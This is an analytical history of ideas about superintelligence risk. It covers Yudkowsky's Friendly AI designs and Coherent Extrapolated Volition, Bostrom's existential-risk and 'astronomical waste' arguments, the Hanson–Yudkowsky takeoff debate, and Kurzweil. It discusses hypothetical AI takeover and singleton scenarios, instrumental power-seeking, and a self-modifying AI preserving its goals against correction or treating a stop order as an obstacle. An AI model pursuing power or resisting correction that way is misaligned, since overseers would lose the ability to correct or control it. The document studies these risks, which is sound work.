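In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traced his final break with the old plan to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had been contrasting blind natural selection with human intelligence, which can look ahead. The story added a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome. All three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called any process that does this an optimisation process. He now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of possible actions, joined to a function that scores those results. The function could reward any kind of result. Greater intelligence makes such a machine better at achieving high scores, but gives it no reason to change how it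 scores.

He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He did not explain how, but presumably a machine still looking for its goal would collect whatever is useful for almost any goal.

Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998, using the example of a universe of park benches. The argument gives good reason to think a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but it does not show that the machines people build will be single-minded optimisers. A reader called Roko commented that his own mind did not work that way, and that the mathematical simplicity of such a machine was no reason to build one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a fixed score.

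Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this was risky. He commented that people who study friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and that someone else is likely to build a powerful AI before they finish. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. This is a good reason for a careful team not to hurry, but a less careful team could still go ahead.

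### The design of 2001

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out his design at nearly book length. He had planned a small companion to an earlier paper on programming an AI, but the draft he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* describes the subject as designing friendly goal systems, rather than making a machine intelligent or choosing its goals.

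At the outset, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because an AI that kept improving would outgrow it. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so it would have to want to be Friendly. This assumption excluded Drexler's plan to confine superintelligences, a plan Vinge had attacked in 1993.

For human readers, Yudkowsky summed up Friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he did not offer this as a definition for a machine. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters favour the left, but both ultimately want to prevent accidents. A Friendly traffic controller should therefore find out which rule prevents more accidents. Its programmers should give it the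 purpose behind their opinions so that it can correct those opinions.

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI pursues anything else, including its own survival, only because it predicts that doing so will lead to Friendliness. For example, if an AI controlling traffic keeps a road open because ambulances use it, and then learns that closing the road would save more lives, it has no separate desire to keep traffic moving. Humans evolved separate desires for things like food and status, which persist even when they do more harm than good. The AI might still seek power as a means to its goal, so getting the goal right matters a great deal.

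The programmers will probably describe the goal imperfectly, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their description as an approximation. Whatever they tell it is evidence about what it should be aiming for, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. For example, suppose the AI is 80% confident that it should demolish a building, and the programmers tell it to stop. It estimates that they would say this 95% of the time if demolition was wrong and 5% of the time if it was right. By the rules of probability, its confidence falls to

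(0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17, or 17%

It therefore leaves the building alone, whereas a machine with a fixed goal of demolishing it would treat the same order only as an obstacle.

This kind of correction works only while the AI has real doubts. If it starts out 99.9% confident, the same order leaves it 98% confident, and it will probably go ahead. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider how it had acquired its goals, so that it could discount one that came from a programmer's error. Ideally, it would act well even if every programmer was wrong about what was Friendly. But the AI would need a standard for what counts as an error, and that standard could also be wrong if the programmers supplied it.

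A seed AI rewrites its own code, so its goal has to survive the rewriting. Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to judge each proposed change by the goal it already has. The Institute later illustrated this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that would make him want to. But the AI has to predict the effects of each change correctly. If it makes a million changes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal unnoticed, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving them all. A machine with a bad goal would protect it in the same way, so a mistake in the original goal could become permanent.

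### Hibbard on who decides

Yudkowsky published praise for the design from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who had his own proposals for safe AI, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that ignoring the political process was a fundamental error. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations adopted by Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the most capable researchers.

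In reply, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a safe Singularity more likely, and said nobody had ever managed it. On 29 May 2003 Hibbard answered that he favoured regulation because unregulated AI would very probably be unsafe, not because he was confident regulation would work. Yudkowsky was right that legislators need a specific rule to vote on, but the lack of a good rule doesn't make unregulated research safe. Yudkowsky could not meet an equivalent challenge himself, since he had no Friendly AI design detailed enough to build.

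In another email that month, Hibbard proposed a form of public control in which society would regulate an AI's values but leave its reasoning alone, as long as the reasoning was accurate. Well-adjusted people would teach young AIs, under public monitoring and the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons. This would give the public some power over the result, but even an excellent teacher can't guarantee that a machine learns the intended lesson.

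In a message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel traced much of the disagreement to whether people expected a soft takeoff or a hard one started by a radical insight in AI design. A single team's precautions matter far more in a hard takeoff.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The 2001 design did not settle what Friendliness was. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to answer this without letting the programmers choose humanity's future. By "volition" he meant roughly what a person would want if they understood their situation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision, but handing him box B would respect his volition.

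Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for everyone at once. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The AI models what each living person wants.
2. It predicts how those wishes would change if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together".
3. It looks for predicted wishes that agree, and takes account of how strong they are and how uncertain its predictions are.
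4. It acts on the wishes that agree, and is cautious about acting where people would still disagree.
5. If people's extrapolated wishes favour some other procedure, that procedure replaces this one.

Suppose a village of 100 people is arguing about a dam. Sixty want it because their crops need water, and forty oppose it because the reservoir would flood their ancestors' graves. A majority vote would approve the dam. Nobody has asked for wells, but the AI predicts that wells would supply the same water and that the reservoir would fill with silt within ten years. If the sixty knew this, they would prefer wells, and the forty would have no objection. The AI therefore helps the village dig wells.

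Suppose that the dam would work and there is no other source of water. Even after learning all the facts and talking for years, sixty people would still choose the crops and forty would still choose the graves. Their wishes do not cohere, so the AI leaves the decision to the village. Its inaction favors the forty, who get what they want for as long as nobody builds the dam. The prediction may also depend on how the AI models people growing up together. Either group might give way, the forty if they first met a farmer whose crops had failed, or the sixty if they first attended a funeral.

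Yudkowsky hoped that the procedure would allow moral progress. If people in 1700 had built an AI to enforce their existing values, it might still be defending slavery. He also hoped that nobody would have a reason to fight over who built the AI, since it would extrapolate the same wishes no matter who programmed it.

He had doubts of his own. In May 2004 he joked that the text should not become "dreadfully obsolete until late June", then added that it had become obsolete in two days. He did not know how to build the machine he described. He also worried that humanity's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible, and considered letting one person look at the predicted result and veto it. But the veto would give that person a great deal of power over humanity, which the procedure was supposed to avoid giving to anyone.

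In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered this an improvement because the theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". He still thought it neglected politics before the Singularity. This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody would have a reason to fight, because a government that can't inspect the program has only the builders' word that its citizens' wishes will count.

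The programmers would also have to decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky's procedure starts from living people, so future generations would count only as far as those people would care about them after extrapolation, but longtermists think future people matter in their own right.

### Smiling faces and proofs

Yudkowsky made the broader case for this research in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a Friendly superintelligence could help people survive other dangers, while an unfriendly one could exterminate them. He thought people misjudged both possibilities because they imagined machines with human motives, or confused what a machine could do with what it would do. He called the second mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the example of concluding that the future will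 be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways for well-meaning builders to fail. In a philosophical failure, the machine does what its builders intended, but they intended the wrong thing. For example, idealists might program an AI to impose communism because they expect it to make people happy. The AI could not reconsider communism if it turned out to make people miserable. He thought builders should specify ends and let the machine discover the means. If programmers had somehow built an AGI before Copernicus, it could still have learned that the Earth goes round the Sun, as long as the programmers understood how to reason from evidence.

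In a technical failure, the machine does something its builders never intended. Yudkowsky's example was Hibbard's 2001 proposal for machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with these pictures.

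Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns to obtain rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard also said, as quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), that his machine would recognise emotions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. This answers the literal example fairly well, but a drug could make people smile and laugh continuously, and a machine could recognise every expression correctly. Whether the drugged people are happy in the sense that matters depends partly on what people value, and a set of labelled faces may not contain that information.

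Yudkowsky's remedy was a rigorous theory. He wanted AI researchers to use theory to choose a design before building it, as engineers do with bridges. Goertzel, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could construct an AGI that was provably Friendly. A proof would require a formal definition of Friendliness, which is harder to produce than it seems, and probably dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. As the title suggests, Goertzel aimed to make a good outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

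A proof also covers only what the formal definition includes. If the definition of human welfare omits friendship, for example, a flawless proof could hold for a machine that isolates everyone. Goertzel's approach avoids this false certainty, but it gives builders no clear way to tell when they have done enough. His objection is more worrying for someone who expects a hard takeoff, since they may get no chance to learn from a machine that is only mostly friendly.

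In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the goal of building a Friendly AI. In the passage reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he argued that any AGI set to maximise a "Friendly" function would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if the Institute believed it had succeeded. Small errors in the function become dangerous because a machine that maximises a score will sacrifice anything the score leaves out.

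### Could one project outrun the world?

If many machines with different goals share power, the goals of any one of them won't determine the future. Yudkowsky's hopes and fears therefore depended on whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He and Hanson debated this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools. It plans to improve in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. He thought a self-improving AI might qualify.

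The disagreement was largely about whether others could copy the improvements. Suppose a project begins with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles its own capacity every month, while the rest of the world barely grows. It will match the rest of the world after 20 months. But if everyone else learns its methods after six months and then grows equally fast, the project will have grown only 64-fold by then, and its share will stay below 0.01 per cent.

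Hanson expected the methods to spread. Farming and industry had each made economies grow far faster than before, but others copied them, and no single farm or factory took over the world. He also thought an intelligent machine would need a huge amount of knowledge, which many companies would build and trade. On this view, laws and markets would affect the outcome at least as much as one machine's goals.

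Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than a stock of knowledge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave the example of Bayes nets, diagrams that let a computer reason systematically about probabilities. He also pointed to human evolution, where people took over the planet with brains not radically different from chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees did not get a share by copying them.

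This comparison gives him some support, but rival companies can read each other's research papers and hire each other's engineers, while chimpanzees could not learn from humans in these ways. Since the debate, several large companies have developed AI systems of similar ability with similar methods, which fits Hanson's picture better than that of a small team with a secret. But those systems learned from data with fairly general methods and did not need people to enter knowledge fact by fact. Neither observation answers the main question of what happens when machines can do most of the research themselves.

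### The loss of hope

By 2013 the Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concentrating on mathematical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's representatives explained that it had spent most of its history on strategy, building a community and teaching rationality, and that other organisations now did these things. Academics also took more interest in its technical work.

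In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) still treated giving a superintelligence the right goals as a research problem, and said his concern did not mean he expected superintelligence soon. But he was already pessimistic about how people would organise the work. In his interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where scientists could share ideas without publishing them and thereby bringing dangerous AI closer. He saw "roughly zero hope" of this happening.

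The institute began a new research programme in 2017 and kept much of it private. In December 2020 it reported that progress had been slower than it had hoped and it was moving away from this work. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post a strategy of "death with dignity", which meant working to improve humanity's chances while expecting to fail. The date made it look like a joke, but his later statements were just as bleak. In 2023 he told an interviewer that nobody would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, within a few years. He hoped instead that people could enhance human intelligence, the route Vinge had preferred thirty years earlier.

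In January 2024 the institute wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and aimed to persuade governments to stop development of smarter-than-human AI.

The institute's failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that nobody else can solve it, because the institute was small and had tried only a few approaches. The 2001 design assumed that programmers would construct an AI's goals, whereas companies now train neural networks on large amounts of data and do not write the goals in directly. This change made the old designs difficult to apply, but it gave researchers real systems to experiment on, which Legg had thought they would need.

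The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2024) changed his mind and concluded that Yudkowsky should express his pessimism in public. Many people think the difficulty of alignment lies between that of building a steam engine and that of landing on the Moon. Decades of work led Yudkowsky to think it much harder, perhaps comparable to the great unsolved problems of mathematics. Haggstrom argued that Yudkowsky's silence would strengthen a consensus that might lead a developer to release an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to speak, though others still have to judge how far his experience with earlier approaches applies to current systems.

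Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that training can produce a machine that behaves well without giving it the goals its developers want. Even a machine that understands human wishes perfectly may not care about them, so its ability to discuss ethics is little comfort. They concluded that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would pursue some alien goal and kill everyone in the process. Critics can accept that this might happen but doubt that it is nearly certain, because imperfect training might produce goals close enough to the intended ones for people to survive.

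The two men called for an international halt, although Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 against giving up dangerous technologies. They also proposed a specific rule, of the kind he had once challenged Hibbard to name, that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Governments would have to agree to inspect one another's data centres and be willing to use force against any country that refused.

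## Existential risk and the size of the future, 1997 to 2014

In the 1990s Bostrom made forecasts much like those of the other Extropians. He then asked what people should do if the forecasts were right, and by 2003 he was using one of the Singularitarians' main reasons for haste to argue for caution.

### A forecast based on the brain

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. He wrote the main text in 1997 and, like Moravec, estimated how much computing a brain does:

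10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>

He rounded this to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and treated it as roughly a maximum, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to send one signal. For a minimum he used 10<sup>14</sup>, which Moravec had calculated from the retina.

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Computer speeds therefore had to double about six times to reach the minimum and about sixteen times to reach the maximum, or about seventeen before rounding. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach the minimum between 2004 and 2008 and the maximum between 2015 and 2024. In an October 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the minimum on schedule.

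Bostrom thought neuroscientists might provide the software by discovering how the brain learns, and made "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years. His evidence was that the same piece of cortex can learn different jobs, as when people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is that flexible, programmers may need to copy only a few learning rules and a simple initial layout. He was right that machines could learn much of what they needed from data. But he doubted that backpropagation, then the usual method of training artificial neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers have since used it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections, without first finding out how the brain learns.

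Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because faster chips alone would speed up the AI's thinking and one machine could copy another's skills. He predicted that people would probably build such machines even without a guarantee that they were safe. In 2008 he added that he had meant to set out only one side of the case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

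### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom said little about the dangers in 1997. In April 2001 he gave a talk about them at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and then expanded it into a paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The paper defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

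Derek Parfit had argued in 1984 that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that left a few survivors, and Bostrom repeatedly cited a 1996 book on human extinction by the philosopher John Leslie. Bostrom's category of existential risk also covers disasters that people survive, if humanity never recovers. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be horrible but would not qualify. He thought existential risks needed separate study because people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work for disasters that permit no recovery.

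He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- **Bangs:** Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. For example, a terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone.
- **Crunches:** People survive but never become posthuman. For example, civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because it has used up the easily accessible coal and oil.
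- **Shrieks:** Some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to copy their mind into a computer becomes superintelligent and stops anyone else from doing the same.
- **Whimpers:** A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value. For example, beings who spend time on play lose out to beings who only work.

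Bostrom's definition of a crunch shows how transhumanist his category of existential risk was. If people lived peacefully for a million years with roughly today's bodies and technology, and then could develop no further, he would count this as an existential disaster. Someone content with such a world could still think extinction terrible, but would have no reason to class the two together.

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft on Friendly AI for further analysis. A flawed superintelligence could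 also cause a shriek, as could a working one whose owners used it to impose their values on everyone.

Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them survive other dangers, particularly nanotechnology. This was close to Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, but Yudkowsky had refused to slow any technology down. Bostrom recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. Biologists, for example, should work on vaccines and sensors before anyone can make new biological weapons.

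Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this figure subjective and did not derive it from his estimates of particular risks. He added that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. If one policy gives a 90% chance of an okay future and another gives an 89% chance of a future twice as good, Maxipok favours the first, although the second has nearly twice the expected value. Bostrom could reply that a future half as good as it might have been is not okay, but that depends on how large a loss has to be before it counts as drastic. The rule works best if okay futures differ little in value compared with the gap between them and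 disaster.

### Ten trillion lives per second

The paper of 2002 did not calculate how much was at stake. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, did so for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
2. An advanced civilisation could use a star to power a planet-sized computer that performs 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second.
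3. A human mind needs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so all these computers could run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once.
4. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about 10<sup>29</sup>. He also made an estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer program could be a person. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the loss would be more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) potential lives per second. By comparison, the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky wanted to stop come to fewer than two per second.

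Bostrom concluded from these numbers that making space settlement more likely mattered more than making it happen sooner, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while an existential disaster loses all the rest. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add trillions of lives, and he thought few other good causes could hope to match that. But he wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

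He did not show the calculation, but a future of a billion years reproduces his figure. Let *T* be the number of years for which space could support life, *p* the probability that people eventually settle it, and *d* the delay. If every settled year is equally valuable, the expected number of settled years is *p*(*T* − *d*). A delay that raises *p* by 0.01 breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*

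which gives

*d* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years and *p* rises from 0.99 to 1, the break-even delay is 10 million years. If *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the break-even delay is nearly 20 million years, because a delay makes no difference in the cases where humanity dies out anyway.

A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one part in a billion. For someone who cared only about saving the people alive in 2000, the delay would have had to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points, or nine million times as much.

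The number of lives per second cancels out of the comparison between delay and extinction, because it multiplies both losses equally. A reader therefore needs to believe only that the future could be very long to prefer safety to speed. The number does matter when people compare preventing extinction with other good causes, such as curing malaria. Bostrom's large populations, living on computers or around other stars, make preventing extinction seem more important than everything else.

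The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed. According to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than the loss from settling it late.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom assumed total utilitarianism, or at least a view on which extra worthwhile lives add value without limit. He also assumed that no other civilisation would settle the supercluster if we failed to. If aliens with similar values would replace us, our extinction would be a much smaller loss.

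Bostrom thought the conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future, but this is true only at very low rates. If people value each year 1% less than the year before, the billion years are worth only about as much as the next hundred years undiscounted, and raising *p* from 0.99 to 1 justifies a delay of one year instead of 10 million. His argument therefore depends on something very close to MacAskill's view that a harm is equally bad whenever it happens.

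The argument also assumes that people can change the risk of extinction. If they couldn't, they could influence only the timing of settlement, and a utilitarian should hurry after all. Bostrom exaggerated when he claimed that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement would outweigh any effect on its date. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk by one part in a trillion justifies a delay of only about nine hours.

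Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed that the fate of a vast number of beings could depend on a few people's decisions about technology. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but Bostrom's calculation shows that large stakes alone favour caution. It does not refute Yudkowsky's other argument for speed, that nanotechnology might destroy humanity first. Under Bostrom's principle, moving fast is right if it lowers the total risk, so after 2003 a utilitarian who wanted to move fast had to argue that doing so was safer.

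### If only people who will exist anyway count

Many people reject MacAskill's view that creating a wonderful life is good. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an action is good or bad only for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so extinction is bad only because it harms them.

Bostrom discussed this view in the same paper. If nobody then alive would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would mean that six billion people lost an average of about 40 years of life each. He considered that a very large disaster, but one roughly comparable with poverty, hunger and disease, so people who hold the view might reasonably work on those problems instead.

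The result changes if some people alive today might live for an extremely long time. Bostrom suggested that a Singularity might occur within our natural lifetimes, citing Vinge's essay. He argued that because forecasters have a poor record, nobody should give such breakthroughs a probability below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of gaining billions of years of experience could outweigh everything else in a person's life. But people can benefit only if they are still alive when the technology arrives, so speed matters to them as well as safety. They have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

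The prediction of a Singularity appears only in this part of the paper. The case for speed depends on something like a Singularity, because otherwise everyone alive today will die before the benefits arrive. The case for putting safety first would still hold if people settled space slowly, over thousands of years, without any machine more intelligent than themselves.

Bostrom put numbers on the person-affecting view much later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded and ended ageing, they would have 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

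(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, although everyone would almost certainly die immediately. Many people would refuse that gamble for themselves, so life expectancy alone is a poor guide to what they want.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, researchers can make the launch safer by waiting. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. His models assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people 40 years to live on average. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. A short delay would therefore lead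 to fewer deaths than the models imply.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom had not withdrawn his 2003 argument. In the paper's preface, he explained that he had left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and warned that other important factors would help determine the best timing overall.

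### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and admits that his account is not unbiased. James Martin, who funded a school at Oxford for research on the problems of the 21st century, provided the first money. For several years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their early work was on the ethics of improving human abilities, partly because the European Union would pay for it.

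The institute also brought Singularity writers and academics together. In November 2006 it started Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky later held their debate, and in 2008 Yudkowsky spoke at its conference on global catastrophic risks. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked there, helped found effective altruism. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from the institute, and its researchers learned from them to choose topics where their work would make the most difference.

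In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until he made it a book of its own. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind also spoke. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) restated the moral case, arguing that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

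### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. The book largely avoids the word "singularity", but it combines several ideas from the earlier discussions into one argument:

1. If the takeoff is fast, one project may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
2. Its machine could then establish a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.
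3. As Bostrom had argued in 1998, a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal. He later called this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever its final goal, the machine will probably want to protect itself and acquire resources, because these help with nearly everything. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. The goal of one machine could therefore decide what happens to all the matter and energy within reach, including everything that future people might have used.

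Bostrom had described a possible singleton in 2002, when he worried that competition would gradually eliminate every activity that did not help beings compete. He thought only a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might prevent this, for example by taxing the most ruthless competitors. In *Superintelligence* the singleton is also the greatest danger, because nobody could correct one that had the wrong goal. *Astronomical Waste* explains why he thought this error would be so serious. A machine that used the galaxies for calculations would destroy the same potential as extinction by an asteroid, even though intelligence would survive.

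The argument is weakest in its first step, where a single project wins. Hanson's objection that rivals copy one another's methods applies to Bostrom's leading project as much as to Yudkowsky's. Bostrom also considered futures with many competing superintelligences, but in those futures no single machine's goal would settle the outcome, and his earlier worry about competition would apply again. The later steps depend less on a single winner, because several powerful machines with carelessly chosen goals could still take resources that people need to live.

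In the book, Bostrom also improved on the 2003 speed calculation by distinguishing state risks, which last as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which people run once when they make a particular transition. The essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* applies these categories to the question of when to launch a superintelligence. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, so every year of waiting adds to the danger. Launching a superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and waiting helps if researchers use the time to make it safer.

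If other dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from the launch by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is a million times the one part in a billion in the earlier calculation. For a total utilitarian, the main reason not to delay is therefore the chance that something else kills everyone first. Choosing a launch date would also require knowing how quickly safety research will progress, which neither calculation estimates.

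### Growth and closure

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and the institute's income rose substantially. Until 2016, about 60% of its funding came from Martin's school, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The institute grew to around 40 staff, with teams working on AI safety, AI governance and biological risks. In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers.

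By then the institute had poor relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Sandberg blames the faculty's slow and rigid administration, and reports that staff once needed 308 emails to access a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

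In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute listed longtermism, effective altruism and existential risk among the ideas it had helped to develop. An institute's account of its own influence is likely to be generous, and Bostrom had written his main papers on existential risk before the institute opened. But it gave people who had argued about the Singularity on mailing lists a place to work alongside moral philosophers, several of whom went on to develop longtermism.

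## Kurzweil, the Singularity Summits and the retreat from the word, 1999 to 2014

Ray Kurzweil brought the discussion to the public while Bostrom was taking it into academic philosophy. Kurzweil, who had made his name with reading machines and speech-recognition software, presented his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) became the best-known book on the subject, and for many readers "the Singularity" came to mean his version of it.

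### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained why he expected progress to keep speeding up:

1. Each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Engineers design new computers on the old ones, for example.
2. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, so its growth rate also rises.
3. Any one method eventually reaches its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off.
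4. Engineers then switch to a new method, and the overall growth continues.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from 49 calculators and computers built since 1890. He worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on each. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Engineers had changed methods four times in that time, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

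Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first ten years then count as 20, the next ten as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last ten, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The bigger difficulty is that a "year of progress", unlike calculations per dollar, has no clear unit.

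### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 and 2045

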